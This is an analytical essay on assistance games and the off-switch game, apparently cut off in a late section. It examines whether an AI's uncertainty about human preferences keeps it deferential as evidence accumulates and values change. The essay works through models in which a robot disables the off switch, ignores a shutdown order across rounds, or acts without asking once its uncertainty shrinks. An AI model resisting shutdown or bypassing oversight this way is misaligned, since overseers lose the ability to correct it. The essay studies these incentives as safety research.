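# Does Reward Uncertainty in Assistance Games Keep an AI Open to Changes in Human Values?

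## Assistance games and their assumption of fixed preferences

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what she wants. The two share one measure of success, how well things go by her standards, but only she knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from her behaviour. AI safety researchers took up these games because AI is usually built to pursue an objective that a designer writes down, which turns out badly when the objective is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt back out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

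A machine that is unsure of its objective should do better than one that is certain, because it has a reason to treat a person's objections as information. That reason is open to doubt, since the machine may lose its uncertainty as it learns and the person's preferences may change.

A *reward function* gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the person likes better. A *policy* specifies an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every situation. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the machine holds before it has seen the person do anything, and the *posterior* is the set it holds after taking the evidence into account.

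A household machine that makes a woman's morning drink might start with a 60% probability that she prefers coffee and a 40% probability that she prefers tea. On the first morning, she reaches for the coffee tin. If people who prefer coffee do this on 90% of mornings, and people who prefer tea do it on 20% (because the tea has run out, or there is a guest), the probability that she prefers coffee rises to 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 87%.

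### The game, element by element

The idea of planning around a goal that the assistant cannot see predates the term "assistance game". *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) added a hidden goal to the Markov decision process, the standard model of planning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The person chooses a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and it stays constant until the episode ends. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but never the goal. The model treats the person as part of the environment, with habits that the assistant has to predict.

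Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a player. Their game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or CIRL, has a human H and a robot R, and these elements:

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, visible to both players | What is in the cupboard, what time it is |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to H and to R | She can reach for a tin or speak; the machine can brew, ask or wait |
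| T | The odds of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Brewing coffee uses up coffee |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ, which only H observes | Prefers coffee; prefers tea |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, the same for both players | 1 for the drink she prefers, 0 for the other, a little less for each interruption |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The prior over the first state and θ | 60% coffee |
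| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much tomorrow's drink counts against today's |

The game begins with an initial state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, the human and the machine observe the state, act, and then see each other's action. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t.

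Because the person and the robot share the same reward, she has a reason to teach it what she prefers. In an example from the paper, a person makes two pieces of stationery and then a robot makes a large batch. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. But the robot would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9, whereas if she made one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. The robot should therefore treat her demonstrations as partly intended to inform it.

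Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a decision problem for a single actor with a hidden state (a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP). This removes the need for each player to reason about what the other knows, which could otherwise make the game very hard to solve. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each of them a rule for the next move. The human's rule covers every value of θ she might have, such as "if you prefer coffee, do this; if tea, do that", so the coordinator never needs to know θ. Since θ is the only private information in the game, the hidden state is the pair (s, θ). For example, fifty kitchen states and two possible preferences make a hundred hidden states.

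Problems of this kind can still take a great deal of computation to solve. Fern and colleagues showed that even their narrower version is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in that class. More importantly here, the reduction implies that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's posterior over θ. A machine that follows such a policy decides whether to ask, wait or give way based only on that posterior and the current state.

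### One draw of θ

The definition describes Θ as a set of possible "static reward parameters", and the rest of the definition also keeps θ fixed. θ is drawn from P₀ once, along with the first state. T produces the next state of the world but not a new θ, and every reward in the sum uses the same θ. When the game is written as a hidden-state problem, θ stays the same from each step to the next with probability 1.

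The kitchen can run out of milk during the game, but the woman cannot stop liking coffee, because her preferences are fixed. The machine updates its posterior over those preferences as evidence comes in, but if the preferences themselves changed, nothing in the game would represent the change.

Assistance games still usually assume fixed preferences. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) draw a single θ with the first state, as the 2016 paper did. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let θ differ from round to round, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play starts, so the players' interaction cannot alter it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) find the same static assumption across existing alignment methods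 generally and call it unrealistic.

How bad the assumption is depends on what θ stands for. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the CIRL paper, discussed this in an interview on the podcast AXRP. If θ is something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, a deep description of what would really be good for the person, then a constant θ is reasonable. But it is doubtful that she observes it at the start, and its connection with her behaviour may be extremely complicated. If θ is instead how she feels from day to day, her behaviour is a decent guide to it, but the claim that it never changes is, in his words, "just wrong". The basic game needs θ to be both constant and easy to learn from watching her, and it is hard to find a reading that meets both requirements.

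### What Russell expects from uncertainty

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another author of the CIRL paper, built a general proposal for AI on this framework. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts commands, requests and even inaction as behaviour.

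Russell expects a machine that is uncertain about human preferences to generally defer to human control. It will also have a "non-negative" incentive to let people switch it off, a result from a later model called the off-switch game. He expects it to be "minimally invasive", leaving alone the parts of the world whose value to people it does not know. Even a machine that knows nothing about someone's preferences can help by widening the range of things that person can do. In a talk that UC San Diego reported, Russell added that an uncertain machine would ask permission before acting. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarised his position in strong terms, saying that AI systems will stay safe because they do not know for certain what people want and have to turn to people to find out.

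The non-negative incentive in these statements may be zero, and the second principle requires the machine to be uncertain initially but not later. The CIRL paper closes with the hope for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", which would mean that the uncertainty goes away when the design works.

Russell also says that uncertainty alone changes very little. If no further evidence about the objective can arrive, the machine can average over the possibilities and pursue the average as though it were certain. In the stationery example, suppose the robot has learned only that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with all values equally likely, and must now work alone. Its best course is to act exactly as if θ were 1/6. An uncertain machine behaves differently from a certain one because it might learn more, and a machine that has already learned θ has nothing more to learn about it.

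### New information, new circumstances, new values

Suppose the woman stops drinking coffee. The machine sees an unopened tin, and at least three different things could lie behind it.

She may have learned that coffee is bad for her heart. She cares about her health and the taste of coffee as much as before, but she would now call some of the earlier cups a mistake by her own standards.

Or she may not want coffee now because she drank two cups at her sister's house before coming home. The state of the world has changed, but her beliefs about coffee and her values have not. The same reward function gives a third cup a low score today, and she will want coffee again tomorrow.

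Or she may have joined a religious community that abstains from coffee, and come to think that abstaining matters in itself. Her former self, given the same facts on the same morning, would still have wanted the cup, so in this case θ is different.

The basic game handles the second case because circumstances are part of the state s. It doesn't naturally accommodate the first, because it assumes the person already knows everything relevant about her own reward. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described an extension, the assistive multi-armed bandit, in which she starts out ignorant of θ and learns it by trying things. His example is a visitor from a society without tea or coffee, whose first choice gives the machine very little information about what she likes. This extension lets the person discover a preference but not replace one, so the third case still requires a θ that can change.

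Carroll and colleagues would generally not count the first two as changes in the reward function either. They find it strange to say that a person's reward function has changed when only her beliefs about the world have changed. They also consider it debatable at best whether someone's reward function has changed when she has just eaten breakfast and so does not want another. But they think these kinds of change are very hard to separate in practice. Current techniques for learning rewards from human feedback capture beliefs, appetites, biases and values together, so the learned function changes when any of them changes.

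A change in values can be modelled formally as a change in circumstances by adding θ to the state, letting T change it, and using a single larger reward function. Carroll and colleagues argue that if she holds one set of values today and another next year, somebody still has to decide which set to use to evaluate next year's cup. Scoring each moment by the values she holds at that moment is also a substantive choice, even if it looks neutral, and they think it has bad consequences. The distinction between circumstances and values is therefore worth keeping, even though the model can be written without it.

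### Two kinds of openness

*Openness to correction* is readiness to be stopped or redirected when the machine's estimate of the person's preferences is wrong. *Openness to value change* is readiness to follow the person's preferences when they have changed since the machine correctly learned them. In both cases the woman says "no coffee" and a good machine puts the tin away, but it would do so for quite different reasons.

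Suppose the machine's posterior puts 87% on a person preferring coffee, but she has always preferred tea. The machine assigns a 13% chance to being wrong and she knows the answer, so her objection is worth hearing. This is the argument from uncertainty, and it concerns error about a fixed fact. Now suppose the posterior correctly puts 99.9% on coffee, but a year later she joins a religious community and her preference changes. The machine had made no error to correct. It would need to assign some probability to θ, the parameter representing her preferences, having changed since it learned it. In a game with a static θ, that probability is zero by construction, even at the start, when the posterior is wide.

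A machine can therefore be uncertain about a person's preferences without allowing for them to change, and vice versa. One machine may be very unsure what she wants and attend to everything she says, while its model assumes that her preferences are fixed. Another may know the current θ exactly and still have good reason to check again next month, because its model allows preferences to drift. Early on, an observer would struggle to tell the first machine from one that is both uncertain and open to change, because it defers often and nothing in its behaviour shows that its reason for deferring is temporary.

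Following the latest preference is not always obviously right either. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Even if the assistant knew exactly what she wanted then and what she wants now, it would still have to decide which preference to serve, and more evidence about either would not settle that. Russell lists changing preferences among the open problems for his proposal.

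The worst outcome here is *value lock-in*, a lasting state in which one set of values determines what happens and people's later changes of mind have no effect. This can happen even if the machine correctly learned the values people held at the time.

Suppose an assistant starts with a prior that gives some weight to the person's actual θ, and can observe her indefinitely. At a late time t, does its uncertainty about her reward still give it a strictly positive reason to let her decide? If so, does that reason cover the case in which θ_t is no longer the θ it correctly learned?

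## Why uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer

Russell's claim that an uncertain machine has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off comes from a model with a single decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with one possible action, a, and a human who can switch the robot off. The human knows the action's value to her, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

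The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once (a), by disabling the switch or bypassing her in some other way. The payoff is U.
- It can propose the action and wait, a move written w(a). She then either lets the action go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can switch itself off (s), for a payoff of 0.

The human and the robot receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game. Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U to her. The expected payoff from waiting is then E[π(U)U]. If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), because it will act if the action looks good on average and switch itself off if it doesn't. The deference incentive is the difference between the two:

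Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ can be positive, giving the robot a reason to wait, only if the robot can learn something about U from her choice. If she pressed the switch at random, the expected value of waiting would be pE[U], where p is the probability that she doesn't press it. That can never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0.

### A human who never errs

A rational human allows the robot's action when its value to the human, U, is zero or more, and stops it when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their first theorem that, with such a human, the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero.

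The proof compares waiting with acting at once and with switching off. Waiting has the same payoff as acting at once when the action is good, and avoids the harm when it is bad. Waiting has the same payoff as switching off when the action is bad, and secures the benefit when it is good. So waiting never does worse than either alternative, and if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative, waiting does better than each of them in some cases. Δ equals the expected harm she would prevent or the expected benefit she would allow, whichever is smaller.

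This is close to a standard result about the value of information, a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that Neth (2025) uses in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Free information cannot lower the expected payoff of someone who will use it well, since at worst it changes nothing. Neth illustrates the theorem with an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks every value of the booking between −40 and 60 is equally likely, booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure she wants the hotel, and booking at once is worth 40 while asking is worth 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the expected gain from asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

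The same thing happens with a Gaussian belief (a bell curve). Suppose the robot expects the action to be worth 1, with standard deviation σ. Acting is better than switching off, so Δ is the expected harm that the human would prevent:

Δ = σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point.

| σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ with a rational human |
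|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

Δ stays above zero in every row, as the theorem requires. But between the first row and the last, σ falls by a factor of eight, while Δ falls by a factor of more than 200,000. Evidence about U shrinks σ, so a robot that learns steadily could keep a positive reason to defer that is far too small to matter if waiting has any disadvantage. At σ = 0, the robot has no reason to defer. Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that it is then indifferent between asking and acting, because it already knows what the human will answer.

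### A human who sometimes errs

People do make mistakes with off switches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red button. They model error with a *noisily rational* human, who usually gets important decisions right and often gets trivial ones wrong:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

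At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows, her choices approach coin flips.

If U is positive, a robot that is certain of U would act if left alone, so Δ = π(U)U − U = −U(1 − π(U)), which is negative because she will sometimes stop a good action. If U is negative, the robot would switch itself off, so Δ = π(U)U, which is also negative because she will sometimes allow a bad action. (The paper prints these two cases the wrong way round, but its general formula for Δ gives the results here.) With β = 0.5, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 12% of the time, so a robot that knows the action is worth 1 has a Δ of −0.12 and does better by disabling the switch.

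Between certainty and wide uncertainty the two effects compete. For a Gaussian belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem gives

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The proof uses an identity for Gaussian variables, E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative to waiting is worth μ, and subtracting μ leaves σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]). The last bracket is the probability that she stops the robot. The case of negative μ works the same way.

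The first term in the theorem is the variance of the robot's belief about the action's value, multiplied by a measure of how well the human's interventions track that value. The second term is the value that would be lost if she intervened at random. When the variance is small, the first term is close to zero, however sensible she is.

If the human is noisily rational and μ is positive, the robot should defer only while its variance σ² exceeds 2βμ. This threshold comes from comparing a good action worth u with a bad one worth −u. The human sometimes stops the good one, which loses u, and usually stops the bad one, which saves u. Under the robot's beliefs, the ratio of the expected saving to the expected loss is e raised to the power u(1/β − 2μ/σ²). For every u, that ratio is above 1 if σ² is greater than 2βμ and below 1 if σ² is smaller.

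With μ = 1 and β = 0.5, the tipping point is σ = 1. At the four values of σ in the table, Δ is now about 0.33, 0, −0.10 and −0.12. Making her far more reliable lowers the tipping point but does not remove it. At β = 0.1 she would wrongly block an action worth 1 only about once in 22,000 times, yet the robot still stops deferring once σ falls below about 0.45. Most of her mistakes concern actions that are only slightly good, and when σ is that low, the robot assigns much more probability to slightly good actions than to harmful ones.

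The result doesn't depend on bell curves or on this particular pattern of error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot any belief and the human any pattern of mistakes. They treat a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function sometimes has its sign flipped, which lets them use ordinary game theory. The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. When the robot would otherwise act, it should defer if

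(chance of bad) × (average harm) × (chance that she stops a bad action)

is greater than

(chance of good) × (average benefit) × (chance that she stops a good action).

In Neth's second hotel example, a booking has a 0.1 chance of being bad, with an average harm of 5, and a 0.9 chance of being good, with an average benefit of 45. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε in either case, the condition for asking her becomes 0.5(1 − ε) > 40.5ε, so Rob should stop asking once ε passes about 1.2%. Neth gives several reasons Rob might expect wrong answers, such as a noisy channel, lying, self-deception and strategic behaviour, and together these could plausibly produce an error rate that high.

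This doesn't contradict the theorem about free information, Neth explains, because deferring differs from learning. Alice's answer still tells Rob something when she is 98% reliable, but if Rob defers, it gives up the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would want that option, because after a "no" there is still about a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. A booking is worth 45 on average if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, so booking against her answer is worth about 2.8. Rob is willing to hear her answer, but it would book the hotel either way.

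Given its beliefs, Rob is right to do this. But Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the game, which was to make a machine safe without anyone having to specify human preferences correctly in advance. Once the machine allows for human error, whether it defers depends on its prior over those preferences, and a good prior is presumably just as hard to write down as a good reward function. This seems to me the most damaging objection to treating the first theorem as a safety guarantee, because it applies even if the human makes only ordinary mistakes.

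### When asking has a price

So far, we have assumed that waiting has no downside. In practice, the human has to read the proposal and think about it, and the robot stands idle until she answers. If each question reduces the payoff by a fixed amount c, the robot should ask only when Δ is greater than c.

If there is a penalty for asking, the robot should ask only when its uncertainty is above a threshold, even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for the robot in the table, which expects its action to be worth 1. It should ask if σ is above about 0.58 and act without asking if σ is below that. At σ = 0.5, it acts without asking, although it sees a 2.3% chance that the action is harmful and knows that the human would catch the mistake. A smaller penalty lowers the threshold but never removes it, because the benefit of asking, Δ, shrinks towards zero as σ does.

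People would want some of this. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless. They suggest treating openness to correction as a matter of degree, because a robot that acts unasked when it is fairly sure may still stop when someone tells it to. That is reasonable for chores like these, but it depends on the robot's uncertainty being well calibrated, since a robot that is wrongly confident will skip the questions that would have exposed its error.

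### One decision and one source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a game with only one decision and leave sequences of decisions to future work. Freedman and Gleave show that a robot can have reason to disobey a shutdown order when the game continues. Their robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to switch off. In a one-round game it would obey. Here, switching off would give up 99 rounds in which it might find something she wants, so its best strategy is to do nothing for the rest of the round and propose the other action in the next.

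They fix this by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she chooses "switch off" when she could have chosen "wait", the robot has no reason to carry on. But this again assumes that she answers correctly, and long plans are harder to judge than single actions. Asking her about one small step at a time makes her answers more reliable but requires many more questions.

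The other restriction is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, collect that information and then decide for itself. The first theorem shows that asking the human is better than acting on present knowledge, but it doesn't compare asking with learning about U in another way.

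A designer might try to keep Δ high by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of the customer's preference before it chooses. Increasing the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait. But the robot produced the most value for the customer when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and less as its uncertainty rose beyond that. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that disregards good evidence is bad at picking which action to propose.

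### When the robot knows things the human does not

U depends on facts as well as preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could still lack a fact she knows, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. Such a robot would have a reason to defer that has nothing to do with θ. If the robot instead knows facts that the human lacks, it can have less reason to defer.

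*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. The human and the AI each see part of the situation, and the paper looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff. The human is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty, so neither of the earlier problems arises.

In their main example, an AI has code that would delete some files for her. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code is legacy or modern, also with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. Running it has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

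| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running code. The human can't tell which code it has, so she refuses on version 1.0, where running it would be worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The expected payoff is 1. Now suppose the AI asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but legacy code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. This raises the expected payoff to 7/4, the highest possible. So an AI that shares the human's goals should sometimes act without asking her, even if she makes no mistakes.

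It seems natural to fix this by telling her more, but that can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues give a variant with three system versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two kinds of code, A and B:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version, the best AI asks about both kinds of code, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full version number, the best AI runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. Because it asks only about code B, she knows which code it has when it asks, so she can refuse on 1.0 and accept on 1.1. If it asked about both, she wouldn't know which code it had, and the expected payoff would be only 7/6.

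*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) contains a related result for a model with separate penalties for the AI's question and the human's oversight. In its off-switch case, asking after both of the AI's possible signals is worse than asking only after the worrying one, because it adds penalties and leaves the human unable to tell when there is something to worry about.

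Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always defers. When communication is limited, more of it doesn't reliably help. They construct games in which allowing the AI one extra message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

These policies maximise her payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function in a model may leave out part of what she cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise it could be bad for her. Some designers would rather not make deference depend on such a payoff calculation. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead builds the willingness to accept shutdown out of separate utility functions, an approach that does not require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

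In assistance games, an AI's reason to defer depends on what it and the human each know that the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, the AI can always defer without loss. If the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never defers. An AI that starts out not knowing θ and learns it from the human's behaviour moves from the first case towards the second, unless the human still has other information the AI lacks.

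## How evidence removes the uncertainty when preferences are fixed

Suppose a robot can watch a person for a long time before it has to choose between acting and letting her decide. If her preferences never change and the robot's model of her behavior is correct, its reason to defer to her shrinks towards zero as it watches. If she makes mistakes, or if asking her carries a penalty, that reason can disappear after only a few observations.

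### How fast the posterior narrows

In the off-switch game, the robot's action is worth U to the human. The robot starts with a Gaussian belief about U, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². It then makes n independent observations, each equal to U plus random noise with variance r. The variance would be higher for a passing remark than for a considered answer.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability density of each observation:

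exp(−(U − μ₀)²/2σ₀²) × exp(−(x₁ − U)²/2r) × … × exp(−(xₙ − U)²/2r)

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the result is another bell curve. The coefficient of −U²/2 in the sum is 1/σ₀² + n/r, and in any bell curve that coefficient is one divided by the variance. So

σₙ² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + n/r)

The observed values affect the curve's centre but not its variance, so the robot could calculate in advance how certain it will be after a hundred observations.

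With σ₀ = 2 and r = 4, a single observation carries as much information as the whole prior, and σₙ = 2/√(n + 1). If the robot's estimate of U stays close to 1, it reaches the four rows of the earlier table of Δ after 0, 3, 15 and 63 observations, and Δ falls from 0.40 to 0.000002. For large n, halving σ takes about four times as many observations. Δ falls much faster, roughly like e^(−nμ²/2r), where μ is the action's expected value, because it depends on the tail of the curve on the far side of zero. (If the action is worth exactly nothing, Δ falls only in proportion to σ, but then it hardly matters who decides.)

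If the human is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty, Δ stays above zero forever. With the noisily rational human from before, at β = 0.5, the robot gains nothing by deferring after three observations, and after four, deferring makes it worse off. If the human is perfectly rational but asking carries a penalty of 0.01, the robot stops asking after 11 observations, when it still assigns about a 4% chance to the action being harmful.

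### What collapse onto the truth requires

The same thing happens when θ has only a few possible values. In the kitchen example, each morning multiplies the machine's odds that the woman prefers coffee by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 if she reaches for the coffee tin, and by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8 if she reaches for the tea. Suppose she prefers coffee and reaches for it on nine mornings out of ten. After ten mornings, the odds have risen from 1.5:1 to about 140,000:1. The natural logarithm of the odds rises by 1.15 a morning on average, so by the law of large numbers it grows without limit.

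This works only if the machine initially gave some probability to her actual preference, if people with different preferences behave differently (in ways the machine predicts correctly), if informative mornings keep coming, and if her preference stays the same. Later models drop the last assumption. The other three can fail even if her preference never changes.

Suppose the woman actually prefers cocoa, which isn't on the machine's list, and reaches for the coffee and tea tins equally often because she has guests. Each pair of mornings multiplies the odds on coffee by 4.5 × 1/8, or about 0.56. After forty mornings, the machine's odds are about 66,000 to 1 in favour of tea. It is as certain of tea as it would have been of a correct answer, and the error can't be detected from the posterior alone.

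The machine's list of possible utility functions may lack the right one because no right one exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Isaiah Berlin's idea that some human values have no common measure, and argues that if he was right, the true utility function that assistance games try to estimate does not exist. A machine can be uncertain about which utility function a person has while still assuming that she has one.

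### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Every morning the woman takes the left-hand jar, which contains coffee. She may like coffee or just like using the left-hand jar. As long as the coffee stays there, watching her will never show which.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of this ambiguity. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

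r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over a whole sequence of states, the added terms cancel in expectation, except for −h(s₀), which depends only on where she started. She can't affect that, so r and r′ imply the same behaviour. In the kitchen, let r be 1 for having coffee, and let h be 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Then r′ gives nothing for having coffee and γ for taking the left-hand jar. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data.

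Swapping the jars would settle the question. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing a certain kind of noisily rational person in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, reveals her reward up to a constant. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change what she prefers.

Changing the environment may not help if the machine doesn't know what mistakes she makes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. If the planner can be anything, any reward function fits her behaviour, even when the machine can already predict everything she does. She may love coffee and choose well, or hate coffee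 and always choose the worst option. She may even want nothing and act out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The explanation in which she wants nothing may even be simpler than the sensible one, because a realistic account of human bias is long and complicated. This last claim is a conjecture. Measures of simplicity also depend on the language used to write the descriptions, but the reversal is hard to avoid in any ordinary language.

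People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and that designers would have to supply such assumptions to a machine. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. It allows the posterior to collapse, but how accurate the result is depends on how accurate the assumption is.

No one would build a machine that gave real weight to the coffee-hating explanation, but milder versions are harder to dismiss. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who learns by trying options and seeing whether they work. Suppose two options work 90% and 50% of the time, but she notices only 80% of the successes. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options work 72% and 40% of the time. An observer that sees only her choices and starts with even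 odds on these two explanations will still have even odds however many rounds it watches.

Intervening can help an observer detect some biases. To test whether a user has confirmation bias and discounts bad results from an option she already trusts, the observer can make that option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user would abandon it, while a biased one would probably keep choosing it. The test doesn't work on someone who only misses some successes, because she sees the forced failures as clearly as anyone else. Few people would want an assistant that sabotages their choices to understand them.

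Inattention causes a similar problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a person comparing two AI answers. The log-odds that she picks one of them equal a default tendency plus her attention times the difference in value. If she picks each half the time, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way she hasn't noticed. More comparisons can show which is true only if her attention is known, and even then, a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. This is like making r a hundred times larger in the Gaussian formula.

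Other kinds of evidence may resolve uncertainty that choices cannot. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between rotated bars. Each choice carried only about 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference between the bars, whereas the time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits. So whether a machine can resolve its uncertainty depends partly on what it can observe besides choices.

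### When the questions stop

A machine may also stop collecting evidence before it is certain. Suppose the woman drinks whatever the machine brews without comment, but when asked which drink she prefers, she answers correctly 90% of the time. The machine starts with a 60% probability that she prefers coffee to tea. She says "coffee", and the probability rises to 93%. A second answer couldn't change that morning's drink, because even if she said "tea", the probability would only return to 60% and the machine would still brew coffee. A machine that considers only the present morning therefore stops asking, although by its own estimate there is a 7% chance that it will brew the wrong drink every day from then on.

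A machine that plans ahead would ask for longer, since several answers together could change what it brews on many later mornings. But suppose it has a probability q of being wrong, and the right drink is worth 1 more than the wrong one. Knowing the truth is then worth at most q/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 0.1 for each question, the machine stops asking, at the latest, when q falls below 0.001. Three answers of "coffee" in a row would bring q below that level. The remaining doubt is small if γ is close to 1 and the penalty is small, but the machine no longer does anything to reduce it.

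Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. Rawat and Rust explain that these estimates converge on the right values only if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. A learner that always takes the action that looks best won't do this. One remedy is to make it sometimes choose at random, though some of those choices will be bad.

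The person can also stop producing useful evidence. Biechy and colleagues prove that a learner with confirmation bias has a positive probability of staying with a worse option forever. An assistant that watched such a learner and assumed she was unbiased would treat her repeated choices as more and more evidence that she had chosen well.

### Doubt that no answer can reduce

Some of these failures leave the machine uncertain forever, but uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only if the human's response could reduce that uncertainty.

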